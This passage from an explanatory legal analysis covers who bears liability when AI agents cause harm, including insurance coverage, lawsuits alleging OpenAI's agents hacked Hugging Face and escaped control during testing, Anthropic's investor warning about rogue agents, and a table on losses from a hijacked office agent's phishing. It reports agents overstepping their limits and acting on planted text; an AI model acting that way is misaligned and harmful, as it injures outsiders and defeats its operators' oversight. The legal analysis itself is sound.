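The firm's insurance may not cover the loss either. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional general liability clauses that exclude harm arising from generative AI. General liability policies rarely cover purely financial loss in any case. Cyber insurance is more likely to cover the loss. Yao notes that at least one insurer now also sells AI liability cover to small businesses.

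American courts have disagreed about whether "computer fraud" coverage in crime insurance policies applies when a false email persuades an employee to send money. In 2016 one appeals court denied coverage because the email was only one step leading to the employees' decision to pay. In 2018 another required an insurer to pay for a somewhat similar fraud. This coverage fits a hijacked agent better than a deceived employee, because no person makes a decision between the planted text and the payment. But many policies exclude losses caused by anyone the customer gave access to, and an insurer may argue that this includes the agent.

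### The lawsuits against OpenAI

The main American lawsuits over agents attacking outsiders concern OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face. On 29 September 2026, a public-interest group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued in a California court. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, quotes LASST's position that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". LASST alleges that people at OpenAI caused the access knowingly or through wilful blindness. It is suing under California's unfair competition and computer crime laws, and wants a court order to stop such practices.

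California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigators. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges unfair competition and public nuisance. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

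Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) reports that Anthropic has warned investors of possible claims from customers and users, under a legal framework it considers uncertain. The company also says it is unclear whether an agent's actions count as a product or a service, and when they bind whoever deployed it. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, quotes the company's concern that AI systems could act harmfully "at scale without human intervention".

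Nobody hijacked the agents in the OpenAI cases, and Anthropic's warning is mainly about agents that go wrong by themselves, though it also mentions security flaws. If the California courts accept that general knowledge of a danger makes a particular attack foreseeable, victims of hijacks could use the same reasoning against developers and operators. The courts' rulings could also show how AB 316 works in practice.

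But OpenAI built the models, ran the agents and set their task, so the courts won't have to divide responsibility among a developer, an operator and a user. They also won't have to decide whether a stranger's crime breaks the chain of causation, because no stranger was involved. Since both suits mainly seek orders and penalties, the courts may say little about compensation. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, came closer to the hijacking problem when he asked whether an innocent user should answer for an unforeseen result, but left the question open.

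### Who would pay for the office agent's phishing

A client's bank would often pay first. If a thief uses a stolen password to transfer money from a consumer's account, the transfer is plainly unauthorised and the bank must largely refund it. European banks can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent, but trusting a message from a known address about a real meeting would rarely count as gross negligence. Many of the firm's clients are probably businesses, though, and their banks may not refund them. The table shows who would probably bear the loss in that case, assuming the firm had no approval step or other limit on the agent.

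| Place | Who would probably pay | Main reason | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most US states | The client | The firm usually has no duty to prevent purely financial loss | A contract with the firm, or a court that follows the Pennsylvania case |
| California | The client, though the firm is at more risk | Courts make exceptions for some special relationships | A finding that the firm's dealings with the client created one; AB 316 alone wouldn't |
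| France | The firm | The general rule on fault covers financial loss | Proof that reasonable limits wouldn't have stopped the messages |
| Germany | The firm, through the GDPR | Ordinary negligence mostly excludes financial loss | Proof that the firm's security was adequate |
| England | The firm, through the UK's version of the GDPR | As in Germany | As in Germany |

The European entries are most certain for a client who loses their own money. If the money belonged to the client's company, the company would find it harder to use data-protection law, which protects individuals. In all these places, the employee who started the agent would almost certainly pay nothing, because employers are liable for their staff's ordinary mistakes. The firm could try to recover its costs from the developer, up to the cap in their contract, and the developer could try to recover its own from the model vendor.
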